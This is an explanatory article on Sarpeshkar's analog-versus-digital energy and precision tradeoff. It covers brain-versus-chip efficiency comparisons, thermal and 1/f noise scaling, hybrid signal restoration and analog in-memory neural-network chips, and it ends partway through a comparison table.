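# Sarpeshkar's Analog–Digital Energy and Precision Tradeoff, and Its Use in Comparing Brains with Computers

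## The efficiency gap between brains and chips, in 1998 and today

The analog–digital energy and precision tradeoff is a claim about how the resources a computation needs depend on the precision of its answer. Analog computation represents a number by a continuous physical quantity, such as the size of a current, and uses the physics of the machine's parts to do the arithmetic. Digital computation spreads the number over several signals that each take one of a few separated values, usually 0 or 1. In the late 1990s, the electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar argued that analog computation uses fewer resources when a rough answer will do, that digital computation uses fewer when the answer has to be precise, and that a mixture of the two, distributed over many wires, does better than either. He offered this as part of the explanation for how the human brain, which consists of slow and noisy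 parts, does so much on about 12 watts.

The question grew out of work on the ear. In his doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Efficient precise computation with noisy components*, Sarpeshkar (1997) described an electronic version of the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. The biological cochlea handles 12 orders of magnitude in sound intensity on an estimated few tens of microwatts. His analog chip, a chain of 117 stages covering 100 hertz to 10 kilohertz, handled 6 orders of magnitude on less than half a milliwatt. No artificial cochlea had done better, but its range was still a million times smaller than the ear's, and it probably used more power. He then extrapolated to the whole brain, and a year later he made the general case in *Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998), published in *Neural Computation*.

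### Signals, spikes and operations

The brain's signalling cells, called neurons, send signals by firing spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses. A spike travels to the neuron's synapses, its connections to other cells, where it can release a chemical transmitter that slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. The size of this change depends on the strength of the synapse and varies continuously. Neurons therefore use a digital-looking signal to produce an analog effect, which is one reason the brain is hard to compare with a computer.

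Precision is the number of distinguishable levels of a quantity, expressed in bits, so 8 bits means 256 levels. Noise limits the precision of an analog signal, and engineers describe this limit by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, doubling the number of distinguishable levels requires four times the SNR, and *b* bits require an SNR of roughly 2^(2*b*). Four bits require about 256, and eight bits about 65,000.

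The usual unit of computation for computers is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two floating-point numbers, which computers store as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. Carlsmith (2020) used FLOP/s throughout *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Dividing operations per second by watts gives efficiency in operations per joule.

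### The comparison in the 1990s

Sarpeshkar's thesis adviser, Carver Mead, had already estimated the gap in his 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*. He assumed that a typical microprocessor performed 10 million operations per second on 1 watt, or 10^-7 joules per operation. For the brain, he multiplied about 10^15 synapses by ten pulses per second to get 10^16 operations per second. On "a few watts", that is about 10^-16 joules per operation, which made the brain a billion times more efficient than the microprocessor. He also estimated that the brain was 10 million times more efficient than the best digital technology he could imagine, so even with that technology, a machine matching one brain would have needed 10 megawatts.

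Mead noted that switching a single small transistor took about a millionth of the energy of a full digital operation, so he did not blame the individual devices. He traced a factor of about 100 to the wires, since most of the energy went into charging them rather than the transistor gates. Digital designers could reduce this factor too, by keeping data close to where the chip uses it. The other factor of 10,000 came from the number of transistors that a digital machine switches for each operation, because it reduces a transistor's physics to a 1 or a 0 and then rebuilds multiplication out of logic gates. Sarpeshkar's analysis of the resources used by analog and digital computation addresses this second factor.

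Sarpeshkar used somewhat different figures. He estimated that the brain performs about 3.6 × 10^15 operations per second on 12 watts, or 3 × 10^14 per joule. He compared it with a 1995 processor, a DEC Alpha, which performed 255 million operations per second and 6.25 million per joule, implying a power draw of about 40 watts. By these figures, the brain performs about 48 million times as many operations per joule as the processor.

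This kind of estimate for the brain is the number of synapses multiplied by the average rate at which spikes arrive at each. At Mead's ten spikes per second, 3.6 × 10^15 operations per second corresponds to 3.6 × 10^14 synapses. Both the synapse count and the spike rate are uncertain. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI forecasting, lists published counts of 60 trillion and 150 trillion synapses for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. With the larger count and ten spikes per second, the cortex would perform 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second.

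Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, estimated the brain's computing rate by a different method. He proposed synapse operations per second as the natural unit because neither instructions nor FLOPs suited the brain. He then calculated, from the energy needed to transmit nerve impulses, that a brain with 10 watts available could perform at most about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second, a little over half of Sarpeshkar's figure. The agreement is good for estimates this rough, but Merkle's figure is an upper limit, and the real rate could be well below it.

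### Lower firing rates

The true figure is probably lower, because the firing rate is the least reliable input. Ten spikes per second is a round number, and recordings from single neurons tend to favour active cells, since silent ones are easy to miss. The average rate can also be estimated from energy use. After each spike, the neuron pumps ions back across its membrane, and the synapses it reaches release transmitter and recover it. Dividing the energy available to the cortex by the total energy used per spike gives the average rate that the cortex can sustain. On this basis, AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that the average cortical neuron fires around 0.16 times per second and is unlikely to fire much more than once per second.

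At 0.16 spikes per second, 150 trillion synapses handle 2.4 × 10^13 events per second, which is 150 times fewer than Sarpeshkar's total. Carlsmith gives weight to metabolic estimates like this one and arrives at 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second for the whole brain. Each arrival of a spike at a synapse counts as one, so the unit is the same as Mead's. At 20 watts, now the more common figure for the brain's power, the range is 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^13 per joule. The choice between 12 and 20 watts changes the result by a factor of 1.7, so it matters much less than the firing rate.

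### The comparison with a current chip

Chips have changed far more than estimates of the brain. According to Nvidia, the B200, an AI accelerator it introduced in 2024, performs up to 4.5 × 10^15 dense 8-bit floating-point operations per second on up to 1,000 watts. "Dense" excludes the doubling that Nvidia advertises for data in which half the numbers are zero in a set pattern. That works out to 4.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, about 720,000 times the Alpha's figure. Using a newer or older accelerator would change this result by a small factor, which would barely affect the comparison below.

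| Estimate of brain operations | Per joule | Brain ÷ 1995 Alpha | Brain ÷ B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^15 per second at 12 W | 3 × 10^14 | 48 million | 67 |
| 10^15 per second at 20 W | 5 × 10^13 | 8 million | 11 |
| 10^13 per second at 20 W | 5 × 10^11 | 80,000 | 0.11 |

By Sarpeshkar's own count, the brain's efficiency advantage has shrunk from about seven and a half orders of magnitude to a little under two. Using the upper end of Carlsmith's range, the advantage is now about one order of magnitude. Using the lower end, the chip performs nine times as many operations per joule as the brain. Most of the change comes from the hardware, which accounts for nearly six orders of magnitude in every row. Recounting the spikes reduces the brain's advantage by a further factor of between 6 and 600.

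Mead's forecast was too pessimistic. He put the ultimate silicon technology he could envision at about 10^-9 joules per operation, and the B200 uses about 2.2 × 10^-13, some 4,500 times less. The two operations are not quite alike, since an 8-bit multiplication is a smaller job than a typical microprocessor instruction, and the Alpha was a 64-bit machine. Part of the gain since the 1990s therefore comes from giving up precision that neural networks don't need. This is the kind of saving the tradeoff concerns, but made within digital hardware. The lower precision can hardly explain all of Mead's error, however.

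Other counts put the gap much higher. NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a post from the US standards institute, puts the brain at an exaflop, or 10^18 operations per second, on 20 watts. The supercomputer Frontier needs about 20 megawatts for the same rate, so the brain appears to be a million times more efficient. But an exaflop is between a thousand and a hundred thousand times Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses, so matching it would mean counting each spike at a synapse as at least a thousand operations. The efficiency gap in such a comparison comes largely from how one defines an operation.

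### What counts as one operation

Sarpeshkar's ratio has the same dependence, since it treats one synaptic event as one operation. This arguably undercounts the brain's work. Mead called the events "complex operations", and a synapse does more than add a number. Its effect rises and decays over time, interacts with other inputs nearby, and changes with experience. A digital machine that imitated all of this would need several FLOPs per event, possibly many. Carlsmith's report discusses the number at length.

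The opposing argument is that a FLOP is more flexible and reliable than a synaptic event. A chip's multiplier can multiply any two numbers in its range to a fixed precision, then do an unrelated calculation on the next cycle. A synapse can only apply its own strength to a signal that is either present or absent, and the result is noisy. Arriving spikes often release no transmitter at all, and energy budgets for the cortex have used a failure rate of one half. A million synaptic events therefore could not replace a million arbitrary multiplications.

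This dispute hardly mattered when the brain was compared with the Alpha. Even if a synaptic event was counted as a hundredth of a digital operation, the brain was still hundreds of thousands of times more efficient, so the simplification didn't change the conclusion that there was a gap to explain. The dispute matters a great deal in a comparison with a B200, because a factor of 100 in either direction is now larger than the gap on any of the three counts in the table. Whether the brain or the chip comes out as more efficient therefore depends on how many FLOPs a synaptic event is assumed to be worth.

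Carlsmith avoids the exchange rate, at least in how he frames the problem. He asks how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and does not assume that the brain itself performs anything like FLOPs. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. At the efficiency of a B200 running at its rated peak, that would take about 220 watts, eleven times what the brain uses. His estimate is very uncertain, though. The only upper limit he gives is 10^21 FLOP/s, which would take about 220 megawatts at the same efficiency, and he puts the probability that even more is needed at less than 10 percent.

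### Peak figures and the cost of moving data

The table also favors the chip in one respect, because it compares the chip's peak rate with estimates of events in a working brain. The brain's 12 or 20 watts cover everything the organ does, including its upkeep and memory. The accelerator reaches its peak only when every arithmetic unit has data to work on. Carlsmith makes the same point about FLOP/s in general, noting that arithmetic units sit idle if a machine cannot store the information it needs or deliver it fast enough. He adds that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. His estimates assume adequate memory and bandwidth, so they do not show which actual computers could do the job.

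Suppose, as a plausible illustration, that an accelerator sustains 40 percent of its peak throughput and that the host computer, networking and cooling add 50 percent to its power use. The delivered efficiency then falls from 4.5 × 10^12 to 1.2 × 10^12 operations per joule. The brain's lead on Sarpeshkar's count rises from 67-fold to 250-fold, and the chip's lead on the lowest count falls from ninefold to a little more than twofold.

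Data movement is a large part of the reason. Mead (2023), revisiting his earlier accounting, estimated that sending a signal off the chip to the circuit board raises the energy needed by at least another three orders of magnitude. Chips that keep their data local have cut the power for the same operation by factors of 10 to 1,000. In the brain, a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it to incoming spikes, so the strength doesn't have to be fetched from a separate memory.

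AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains with computers by communication instead of arithmetic. It uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark that measures how fast a machine follows links through a large network. If each spike through a synapse counts as following one link, the brain achieves 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, which was between roughly equal to and about ten times better than the supercomputers of the time. Those machines drew megawatts. Per joule, the brain is therefore ahead by a factor of at least tens of thousands, although nearly the same count of events puts it roughly level with a B200 in arithmetic.

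## How the cost of analog and digital computation grows with precision

### The parts needed for a rough answer

Analog circuits need almost no hardware to add numbers. Charge cannot build up where wires meet, so the current flowing out of a junction equals the sum of the currents flowing in (Kirchhoff's current law). If the incoming currents represent numbers, the junction adds them without any transistors.

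A digital machine computes the same sum with logic gates. For each binary digit, it uses a full adder, a circuit that adds one digit from each number and the carry from the digit to the right, and produces one digit of the sum and a new carry. Sarpeshkar counted about 240 transistors for an 8-bit adder, or about 30 per digit. Gordon College's *Basic Circuits* teaching notes give 22 transistors per full adder, or 176 for eight. The number depends on the style of logic.

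Multiplication shows a similar gap. When a transistor's gate voltage is low enough, in the subthreshold range, the current through the transistor rises exponentially with that voltage. The voltage therefore represents the logarithm of the current, and adding two voltages multiplies the currents. Sarpeshkar estimated that an analog multiplier needs four to eight transistors, and the patent *Current-mode analog multipliers for artificial intelligence* describes one that uses four. He estimated about 3,000 for an 8-bit digital multiplier, which looks a little high. A simple design uses 64 AND gates to multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other, then 56 adders to sum the results. At six transistors per gate and 30 per adder, the total is about 2,100. Even at this lower count, the digital circuit needs a few hundred times as many transistors as the analog one.

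Analog circuits have this advantage because they use fewer parts, and they lose it when a digital circuit needs equally few. *Exploiting Inherent Error-Resiliency of Neuromorphic Computing to achieve Extreme Energy-Efficiency* (2018) compares a digital inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, with a simple analog amplifier. Each has two transistors, and they draw the same power at the same bandwidth and a suitable supply voltage. Multiplying two one-bit numbers is nearly as simple and takes a single logic gate. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, reviewed chips that sum one-bit products as charge on a wire. They use about 4 femtojoules (4 × 10^-15 joules) or less per multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Fully digital chips with a similar layout come close to that figure. Analog circuits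 therefore have the largest advantage when a rough answer is enough but a digital circuit would still need many parts.

### Thermal noise and the cost in power

A digital adder gains one more bit of precision by adding a full adder and its wires. An analog adder represents the whole number on one wire, so each extra bit requires four times the SNR on that wire.

Part of the noise is thermal. Electrons move at random, so even a steady current fluctuates slightly. A capacitor, which stores charge, averages out these fluctuations, and the mean square of the voltage noise left on it is kT/C. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the absolute temperature and C is the capacitance. The current does not appear in this expression, and Tobi Delbruck, in notes on light-sensing circuits, gives an example where it cancels out. A larger current fluctuates less relative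 to its size, but it also makes the circuit faster, so the circuit passes more of the fluctuation.

Each extra bit requires a capacitor four times as large. A larger capacitor takes longer to charge, so keeping the original speed requires four times the current and, at a fixed supply voltage, four times the power. Power therefore grows in proportion to SNR, and so exponentially with the number of bits.

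The smallest possible cost follows from the same reasoning. Brenna, Bettini and colleagues (2015), in *Fundamental Power Limits of SAR and ΔΣ Analog-to-Digital Converters*, derive it for a circuit that charges one capacitor in each cycle:

1. The largest sine wave that fits within a supply voltage V has a mean square of V²/8.
2. Dividing this by the noise, kT/C, gives an SNR of CV²/(8kT), so the capacitor must be at least 8kT × SNR/V².
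3. Charging that capacitor from the supply takes CV² joules, which comes to 8kT × SNR.

The supply voltage drops out, and so does everything about the transistors. The limit depends only on temperature and SNR.

Engineers knew this limit before Sarpeshkar, from work by Bedrich Hosticka in 1985 and Eric Vittoz in 1990, and the comparison with digital circuits follows easily from it. The circuit-design thesis *Power, accuracy and noise aspects in CMOS mixed-signal* plots the thermal minimum against the power of a digital processor and predicts an advantage for the digital one at high SNR. Sarpeshkar's contribution was to combine thermal noise with a second kind of noise in equations that relate precision to both power and chip area. He then used the equations to find the most efficient mixture of analog and digital, and applied the answer to the brain.

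### 1/f noise and the cost in area

The second kind is 1/f noise, which is strongest at low frequencies. In a transistor it comes largely from defects that capture and release charge. Increasing the current does not reduce this noise relative to the signal, but enlarging the transistor does, because the fluctuations of many defects partly average out. The noise power is inversely proportional to the transistor's area.

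Adding the two kinds of noise, each as a fraction of the signal power, gives

1/S = C_w/P + C_f/A

where S is the SNR of the output, P is the total power and A is the total area of the circuit. C_w is a constant for thermal noise, also called white noise, and C_f is a constant for 1/f noise. Both depend on the task and the technology. C_w rises with the speed of the computation and with the number of devices that contribute noise, so it is larger for a long chain of analog stages, in which noise accumulates. C_f depends on the manufacturing process and on the range of frequencies that the circuit uses. Solving for power and for area gives Sarpeshkar's resource equations for analog computation:

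P = C_w × S / (1 − C_f × S/A)

A = C_f × S / (1 − C_w × S/P)

This form assumes subthreshold transistors. At higher currents, a transistor of fixed shape gains less from each extra unit of current, so power rises even faster with SNR.

With unlimited area, the first equation reduces to P = C_w × S, the proportional growth derived above. With a fixed area, the denominator shrinks as S rises and reaches zero when S equals A/C_f. At half of that SNR, the circuit needs twice the power that thermal noise alone would require. It needs ten times as much at 90 percent and a hundred times as much at 99 percent. At the limit, 1/f noise alone accounts for all the noise that the required precision allows, so thermal noise would have to be zero, which no finite current can achieve. Only a larger circuit can raise the limit, and each additional bit requires four times the area.

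Counting transistors overstates how much space an analog circuit saves. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018) points out that analog designs usually avoid the smallest transistors available and can end up larger than their digital equivalents.

### Digital cost and the crossover

Each wire in a digital circuit only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1, whatever the precision of the whole number. The circuit also restores its signals, pushing each voltage back to the nearest allowed value, so small amounts of noise do no harm. Sarpeshkar's equations for digital computation are

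P = L_p × log₂(1 + S)

A = L_a × log₂(1 + S)

where L_p and L_a are constants for the power and area of the logic. The logarithm of the SNR is about twice the number of bits, so both costs grow in proportion to the bits. *Recent Development in Analog Computation* (2015) describes the contrast in terms of bits: the cost of precision grows exponentially in analog systems and polynomially in digital ones.

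Cressman and Sarpeshkar (2026), in *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems*, restate the argument in an appendix and plot analog and digital power consumption against SNR. The analog curve starts well below the digital one because L_p covers the switching of many transistors and C_w covers only a few. It then rises in proportion to SNR, while the digital curve hardly rises. The curves meet at the crossover, the precision at which both versions use the same power. At higher SNR, the analog curve becomes vertical at the limit that 1/f noise sets for a fixed area.

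In *Analog synthetic biology*, Sarpeshkar (2014) attributes the crossover to how each kind of computation distributes information. An analog circuit processes all the bits at once on a single channel, which takes few resources until that channel needs extremely low noise. A digital circuit spreads the bits over many channels that exchange carries, and none of those channels has to be precise.

### From 8 bits to 16

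Over the range of precision that computers commonly use, the energy needed for analog computation grows much faster than the energy needed for digital computation. Going from 8-bit to 16-bit addition multiplies the number of distinguishable levels by 2^8, or 256. Cressman and Sarpeshkar note that in an analog circuit limited by thermal noise, this multiplies the energy needed by (2^8)², or 65,536. A digital adder needs 16 full adders instead of eight, so its energy use doubles.

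The resources needed for digital multiplication grow faster, because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other. Murmann's example of a 3-bit multiplier uses nine AND gates. An 8-bit multiplier uses 64 and a 16-bit one uses 256, so going from 8 to 16 bits roughly quadruples the resources needed. Sarpeshkar's logarithmic formula underestimates this growth, but a factor of 4 is still far smaller than the factor of 65,536 for analog circuits.

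The thermal minimum allows a comparison in joules, since 8kT is about 3.3 × 10^-20 joules at room temperature. Murmann gives 75 femtojoules for a 16-bit digital multiply-accumulate on a 28-nanometer chip. The 8-bit and 4-bit digital figures below are estimates, made by dividing that measurement by four each time the number of bits halves.

| Precision | SNR | Analog minimum (joules) | Digital multiply-accumulate (joules) | Digital ÷ analog minimum |
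|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 256 | 8 × 10^-18 | 5 × 10^-15 | 550 |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 2 × 10^-15 | 1.9 × 10^-14 | 9 |
| 16 bits | 4.3 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^-10 | 7.5 × 10^-14 | 0.0005 |

The estimates are plausible because Murmann reports digital energies below 10 femtojoules for low precision and newer technology. At 16 bits, even a perfect analog circuit would use about 1,900 times as much energy as an ordinary digital one. At 4 bits, an analog circuit could use hundreds of times its theoretical minimum energy and still match the digital circuit.

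The columns are not strictly comparable, because one gives the theoretical minimum energy for handling a single signal and the other gives the energy used by a working circuit. Practical analog circuits use a few orders of magnitude more power than the fundamental limit, according to *Power, accuracy and noise aspects in CMOS mixed-signal*. Each factor of ten above the limit lowers the precision at which analog and digital circuits use equal energy by roughly two bits. On the table's assumptions, this crossover is at about 10 bits for a perfect analog circuit, about 8 bits for one that uses ten times the minimum, a little under 6 for one that uses a hundred times the minimum, and just over 3 for one that uses a thousand times.

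### Why the crossover has no universal value

According to Murmann, analog circuits can have an advantage over digital ones typically below 8 bits of precision. That limit seems high if the comparison is with digital arithmetic alone, but a digital processor also has to fetch its numbers from memory. With accesses to local memory included, Murmann finds it hard to get a digital 8-bit multiply-accumulate below 150 to 200 femtojoules, which is 70 to 90 times the analog minimum. An analog array that keeps one set of numbers in place avoids many of those accesses. Much of its advantage would then come from moving less data rather than from the relation between noise and precision.

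Sharing a wire also lowers the minimum energy per operation. Strachan (2025), in slides on computing inside memory chips, gives less than 1 femtojoule per 8-bit multiply-and-add in a 60-by-60 grid, excluding the energy needed to convert the results to digital form. This is less than half the 8-bit minimum in the table, but it breaks no physical law because the thermal limit applies to each signal. In such a grid, 60 products add up on one wire and share the energy needed to keep its noise low.

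Manufacturing flaws, by contrast, lower the crossover. Two capacitors or transistors with the same design are never exactly alike, and this mismatch distorts the answer. Larger devices match better, so designers can improve accuracy by making devices larger, but larger devices take more energy to charge. Brenna and colleagues calculated the minimum energy for one common type of converter in 65-nanometer technology and found that mismatch, rather than thermal noise, sets it. Their figures imply an energy about 14 times the thermal limit. By the rule of thumb above, that would lower the crossover by a little more than two bits.

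Mismatch is easier to correct than noise because it stays largely constant, so a circuit can measure it and compensate. In a 2004 article for ACM Queue, Murmann and Boser describe a 12-bit converter in which digital correction made up for the inaccuracy of a simpler amplifier. In the converter's first stage, this amplifier used a third of the power of the usual precise one. Such calibration can bring an analog circuit closer to its thermal limit, though the correction itself takes some power and area.

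Smaller transistors have mostly helped the digital side. They hold less charge and run on lower voltages, so each switching operation takes less energy, and digital circuits still use far more energy than their physical minimum, Landauer's limit on the energy of erasing a bit. The analog minimum of 8kT × SNR does not change with transistor size. Lower supply voltages make analog design harder, since a smaller signal needs quieter circuits to keep the same SNR. Annema, Nauta and colleagues (2005) found in *Analog Circuits in Ultra-Deep-Submicron CMOS* that, in very small transistors, increasing the area no longer improves matching unless the designer accepts higher power or actively cancels the errors. Murmann and Boser estimated that microprocessor performance had grown more than a thousandfold over 15 years, while analog-to-digital converter performance had grown only tenfold. A crossover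 calculated for the transistors of the 1990s is therefore probably too high for current chips.

The same pattern can appear outside electronics. In his 2014 paper, Sarpeshkar analyzed how a yeast cell could add two numbers represented by quantities of protein. The analog version needs two genes that make the same protein, which accumulates. A digital version for N bits needs 17N − 7 separate protein signals, or 163 for 10 bits. He assumed that a digital 1 takes 20,000 protein molecules, and calculated a crossover of nearly 10 bits for power and nearly 8 bits for the number of molecules. With 2,000 molecules for a 1, the crossover for power falls to about 7 bits. So even within one cell, whether analog or digital is more efficient depends on which resource is scarce and how reliable the digital signals have to be. At the 10-bit crossover, a single addition would use almost the cell's entire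 energy supply, so a cell would benefit from working at much lower precision.

Sarpeshkar concludes that all computations have crossover curves like these, with only the location of the crossover changing. This claim is well supported at high precision, because resource use that quadruples with every added bit must eventually exceed resource use that grows as a modest power of the number of bits. At low precision, the claim depends on whether a physical process can do the task with few resources, as it can for addition, multiplication and filtering. Comparing two passages of text letter by letter has no obvious physical shortcut, so an analog circuit may have no advantage for that task at any precision.

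## Hybrid computation in circuits and in the brain

### Why long analog chains fail

Most useful computations take many steps, and analog circuits handle long sequences badly. Each stage adds its own noise and passes on the noise it receives, because noise and signal are both voltages on the same wire. In a chain of *n* identical stages with independent noise, the noise power at the end is *n* times that of one stage. The SNR is therefore *n* times lower, and a chain of 16 stages loses two bits. Restoring the original precision requires cutting each stage's noise power by a factor of *n*. Where thermal noise dominates, each stage then needs *n* times the power, so the whole chain needs *n*² times the power of one original stage, or a hundred times for ten stages.

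Digital circuits avoid the problem because each gate restores its signal, removing any noise too small to flip a bit.

Noise also limits what an analog machine can compute in principle. A noiseless voltage could store infinitely many digits. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, showed that even arbitrarily small noise reduces such machines, including networks of spiking neurons, to the power of finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. Any advantage of analog computation over digital must therefore come from using fewer resources.

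### Restoring the signal every few steps

In a 1999 patent filing, *Analog computation device using separated analog signals*, Sarpeshkar described a way to keep analog arithmetic efficient while stopping noise from building up. A few analog stages do the computing. A restorer then compares the result with a set of thresholds and replaces it with the nearest of *M* allowed levels. He called the stages and restorer together a hybrid link. The restorer can be an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) followed directly by a digital-to-analog converter.

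The restorer works only if noise has not pushed the signal past a threshold. Sarpeshkar gave an error rate of 10^-12 for noise below one-sixteenth of the spacing between levels. This looks conservative, because the nearest threshold is half a spacing away, or eight times the noise, and normally distributed noise goes that far only about once in 10^15 tries. Restoration also rounds the signal to the nearest level, so it discards any detail finer than the spacing.

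Engineers had already proposed logic with more than two levels. Those circuits compute with whole numbers, using rules that depend on the number of levels. In a hybrid link, by contrast, the stages between restorers still add currents or multiply a current by a time, and the physics is the same at any precision.

The other half of the remedy is to divide the number among several wires. An 8-bit number can go to two analog processors of 4 bits each, or to four of 2 bits. When one processor overflows, it sends a carry to its neighbor, as a digital adder does. Doubling the precision then takes roughly twice as many processors, but none of them needs lower noise. But an analog input must still pass through a full 8-bit converter before the circuit can divide it, so the scheme is worthwhile only if enough computation follows.

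### How often to restore

Restorers use energy too. Placing one after every stage is wasteful, but spacing them far apart forces each stage to be very quiet. A simple model, offered here as an illustration, shows the balance. Let *a* be the energy of an analog stage when a restorer follows it directly, and *R* the energy of the restorer. With *n* stages per restorer, each stage needs *n* × *a*, by the argument above, plus its share of the restorer:

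energy per stage = *n* × *a* + *R*/*n*

The energy per stage is lowest when *n* = √(*R*/*a*). If a restorer uses nine times as much energy as a stage, it is best to place one after every three stages. This uses 6*a* per stage, compared with 10*a* when a restorer follows every stage. Sarpeshkar's patent also shows three stages per restorer, but as an example, without an energy calculation.

Each extra bit of precision quadruples *a*, while the energy of a low-precision converter grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. More precise circuits should therefore restore more often. Kunal, Ramprasath and colleagues found this pattern when they applied Sarpeshkar's restoration principle to neural networks in *Automated synthesis of mixed-signal ML inference hardware under accuracy constraints*. Their software lets noise accumulate over several layers and inserts a converter before the noise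 exceeds a set limit. It could run up to four layers between conversions at 4 bits, but only two at 6 bits.

The calculated energy use for the image classifier ResNet18 was 3.14 microjoules per image, compared with 18.74 microjoules for a 6-bit digital version with almost the same accuracy. These figures come from a model, and nobody has measured them on a chip.

### The best SNR for one wire

How precise should each wire be? Suppose that a wire costs a fixed amount *F*, for the circuits that have to run whatever the signal, plus *c* × *S*, where *S* is its SNR. By Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, it carries log₂(1 + *S*) bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. The cost per bit is

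(*F* + *cS*) / log₂(1 + *S*)

A very noisy wire spends the fixed cost on little information. A very quiet one spends too much on its last few bits. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best SNR:

(1 + *S*) ln(1 + *S*) − *S* = *F*/*c*

With *F*/*c* = 10, the solution is an *S* of about 7, or 3 bits per wire, which requires 5.7*c* per bit. Anything from 2 to 4 bits per wire comes within 15 percent of this minimum, but 1-bit wires require 11*c* per bit and 8-bit wires 33*c*. Carrying 24 bits requires 136*c* on eight 3-bit wires and nearly 17 million *c* on a single wire.

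A bit in this formula represents less precision than the bits used so far, because a signal can take two independent values per second for each hertz of bandwidth. An SNR of 7 therefore gives only about 1.5 bits per value, or roughly three distinguishable levels. Values of 4 bits need an SNR of about 256, and they would be the best choice only if the fixed energy use were nearly 1,200 times *c*.

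The numbers are only illustrative, but Sarpeshkar reached the same general conclusion in 1998, that the most efficient machine spreads its information over many wires, each with an optimal SNR. The 1/f noise in his resource equations lowers the optimum when the chip area is fixed. Carries between wires add to the fixed overhead, which raises the optimum again.

### Counting to 4,096

Cressman and Sarpeshkar illustrate the three kinds of computation with a circuit that must detect when the number of incoming pulses exceeds 2^12 − 1, or 4,095.

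The digital version is a chain of twelve 1-bit units. Each pulse flips the first unit, every second flip of a unit flips the next, and an overflow from the last signals that 4,096 pulses have arrived. The analog version is a single capacitor. Each pulse adds a little charge, and the 4,096th pushes the voltage over a threshold, making the circuit fire a spike and reset. Each pulse changes the voltage by only 1/4,096 of its range, so the circuit needs a large capacitor and a low-noise amplifier. The hybrid version uses three smaller capacitors, each of which fires and resets after 16 steps. Each spike adds one step to the next capacitor, so the third fires after 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 pulses.

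Cressman and Sarpeshkar compare the designs only in words and conclude that the hybrid uses its parts more efficiently and needs less power. The table adds rough energy estimates for one full count. The noise column includes the thermal minimum of 8kT × SNR for each time a capacitor fills. The switching column includes 0.3 femtojoules for each flip or spike, the energy Murmann assumes for one logic gate.

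| Design | Units | Levels per unit | Flips or spikes | Switching energy (fJ) | Minimum energy set by noise (fJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 12 | 2 | 8,190 | 2,500 | negligible |
| Analog | 1 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.3 | 550 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 16 | 273 | 82 | 2.3 |

On these assumptions, the hybrid uses about a thirtieth as much energy as the digital counter and less than a sixth as much as a perfect analog one. Real analog circuits use many times the thermal minimum, which would increase the single capacitor's energy use far more than that of the three small ones. But the estimate leaves out the amplifiers that detect threshold crossings. They draw current constantly, so if pulses arrive slowly, they could use more energy than everything in the table.

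Sarpeshkar's group has built hardware of this kind. Sarpeshkar described a chip that adds 16-bit numbers with four interacting 4-bit analog units. The chip shows that adding units can increase precision, but Cressman and Sarpeshkar give no energy comparison with a digital adder. They also mention a spike-based analog-to-digital converter that was the most energy-efficient in the world when it appeared.

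### What analog AI chips achieve

Chips for neural networks provide a much larger test of mixing analog and digital computation. These networks multiply inputs by stored weights and add up the products, and they tolerate small errors. In analog in-memory computing, each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. An ADC then converts the sum into a digital number. An analog in-memory chip usually performs only one analog step before each conversion, so it resembles Sarpeshkar's scheme with the restorers as close together as possible.

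*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a prototype from IBM and Micron that joins a logic chip to flash memory. Each memory cell stores one of 16 conductances, and the inputs have 8 bits. The errors in the results are equivalent to those from weights of between 3 and 4 bits. The ADCs count how often a small capacitor fills and empties, like the units in the counting example. At its most efficient, the prototype performed 4.2 trillion operations per joule, or about 240 femtojoules per operation, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations.

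The team tested it on sorting small photographs into categories. With 10 categories, accuracy fell from 96.39 percent in software to 95.96 percent. With 100 categories, it fell from 79.8 to 76.57 percent, so the lost precision matters more in the harder task.

Narayanan and colleagues compare their chip with several others, including an analog one from 2025 that uses resistive memory and a fully digital one from 2026 that computes inside ordinary on-chip memory (SRAM).

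| Chip | Weights stored | Precision | Energy per operation (fJ) | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog, flash (2026) | 24 million | 8-bit inputs, 3- to 4-bit weights | 240 | 0.43 points (10 categories), 3.23 (100 categories) |
| Analog, resistive memory (2025) | 64,000 | 8-bit inputs, error of about 7% | 48 | 1.6 points (handwritten digits) |
| Digital, SRAM (2026) | 128,000 | 8-bit inputs and weights | 16 | not given |

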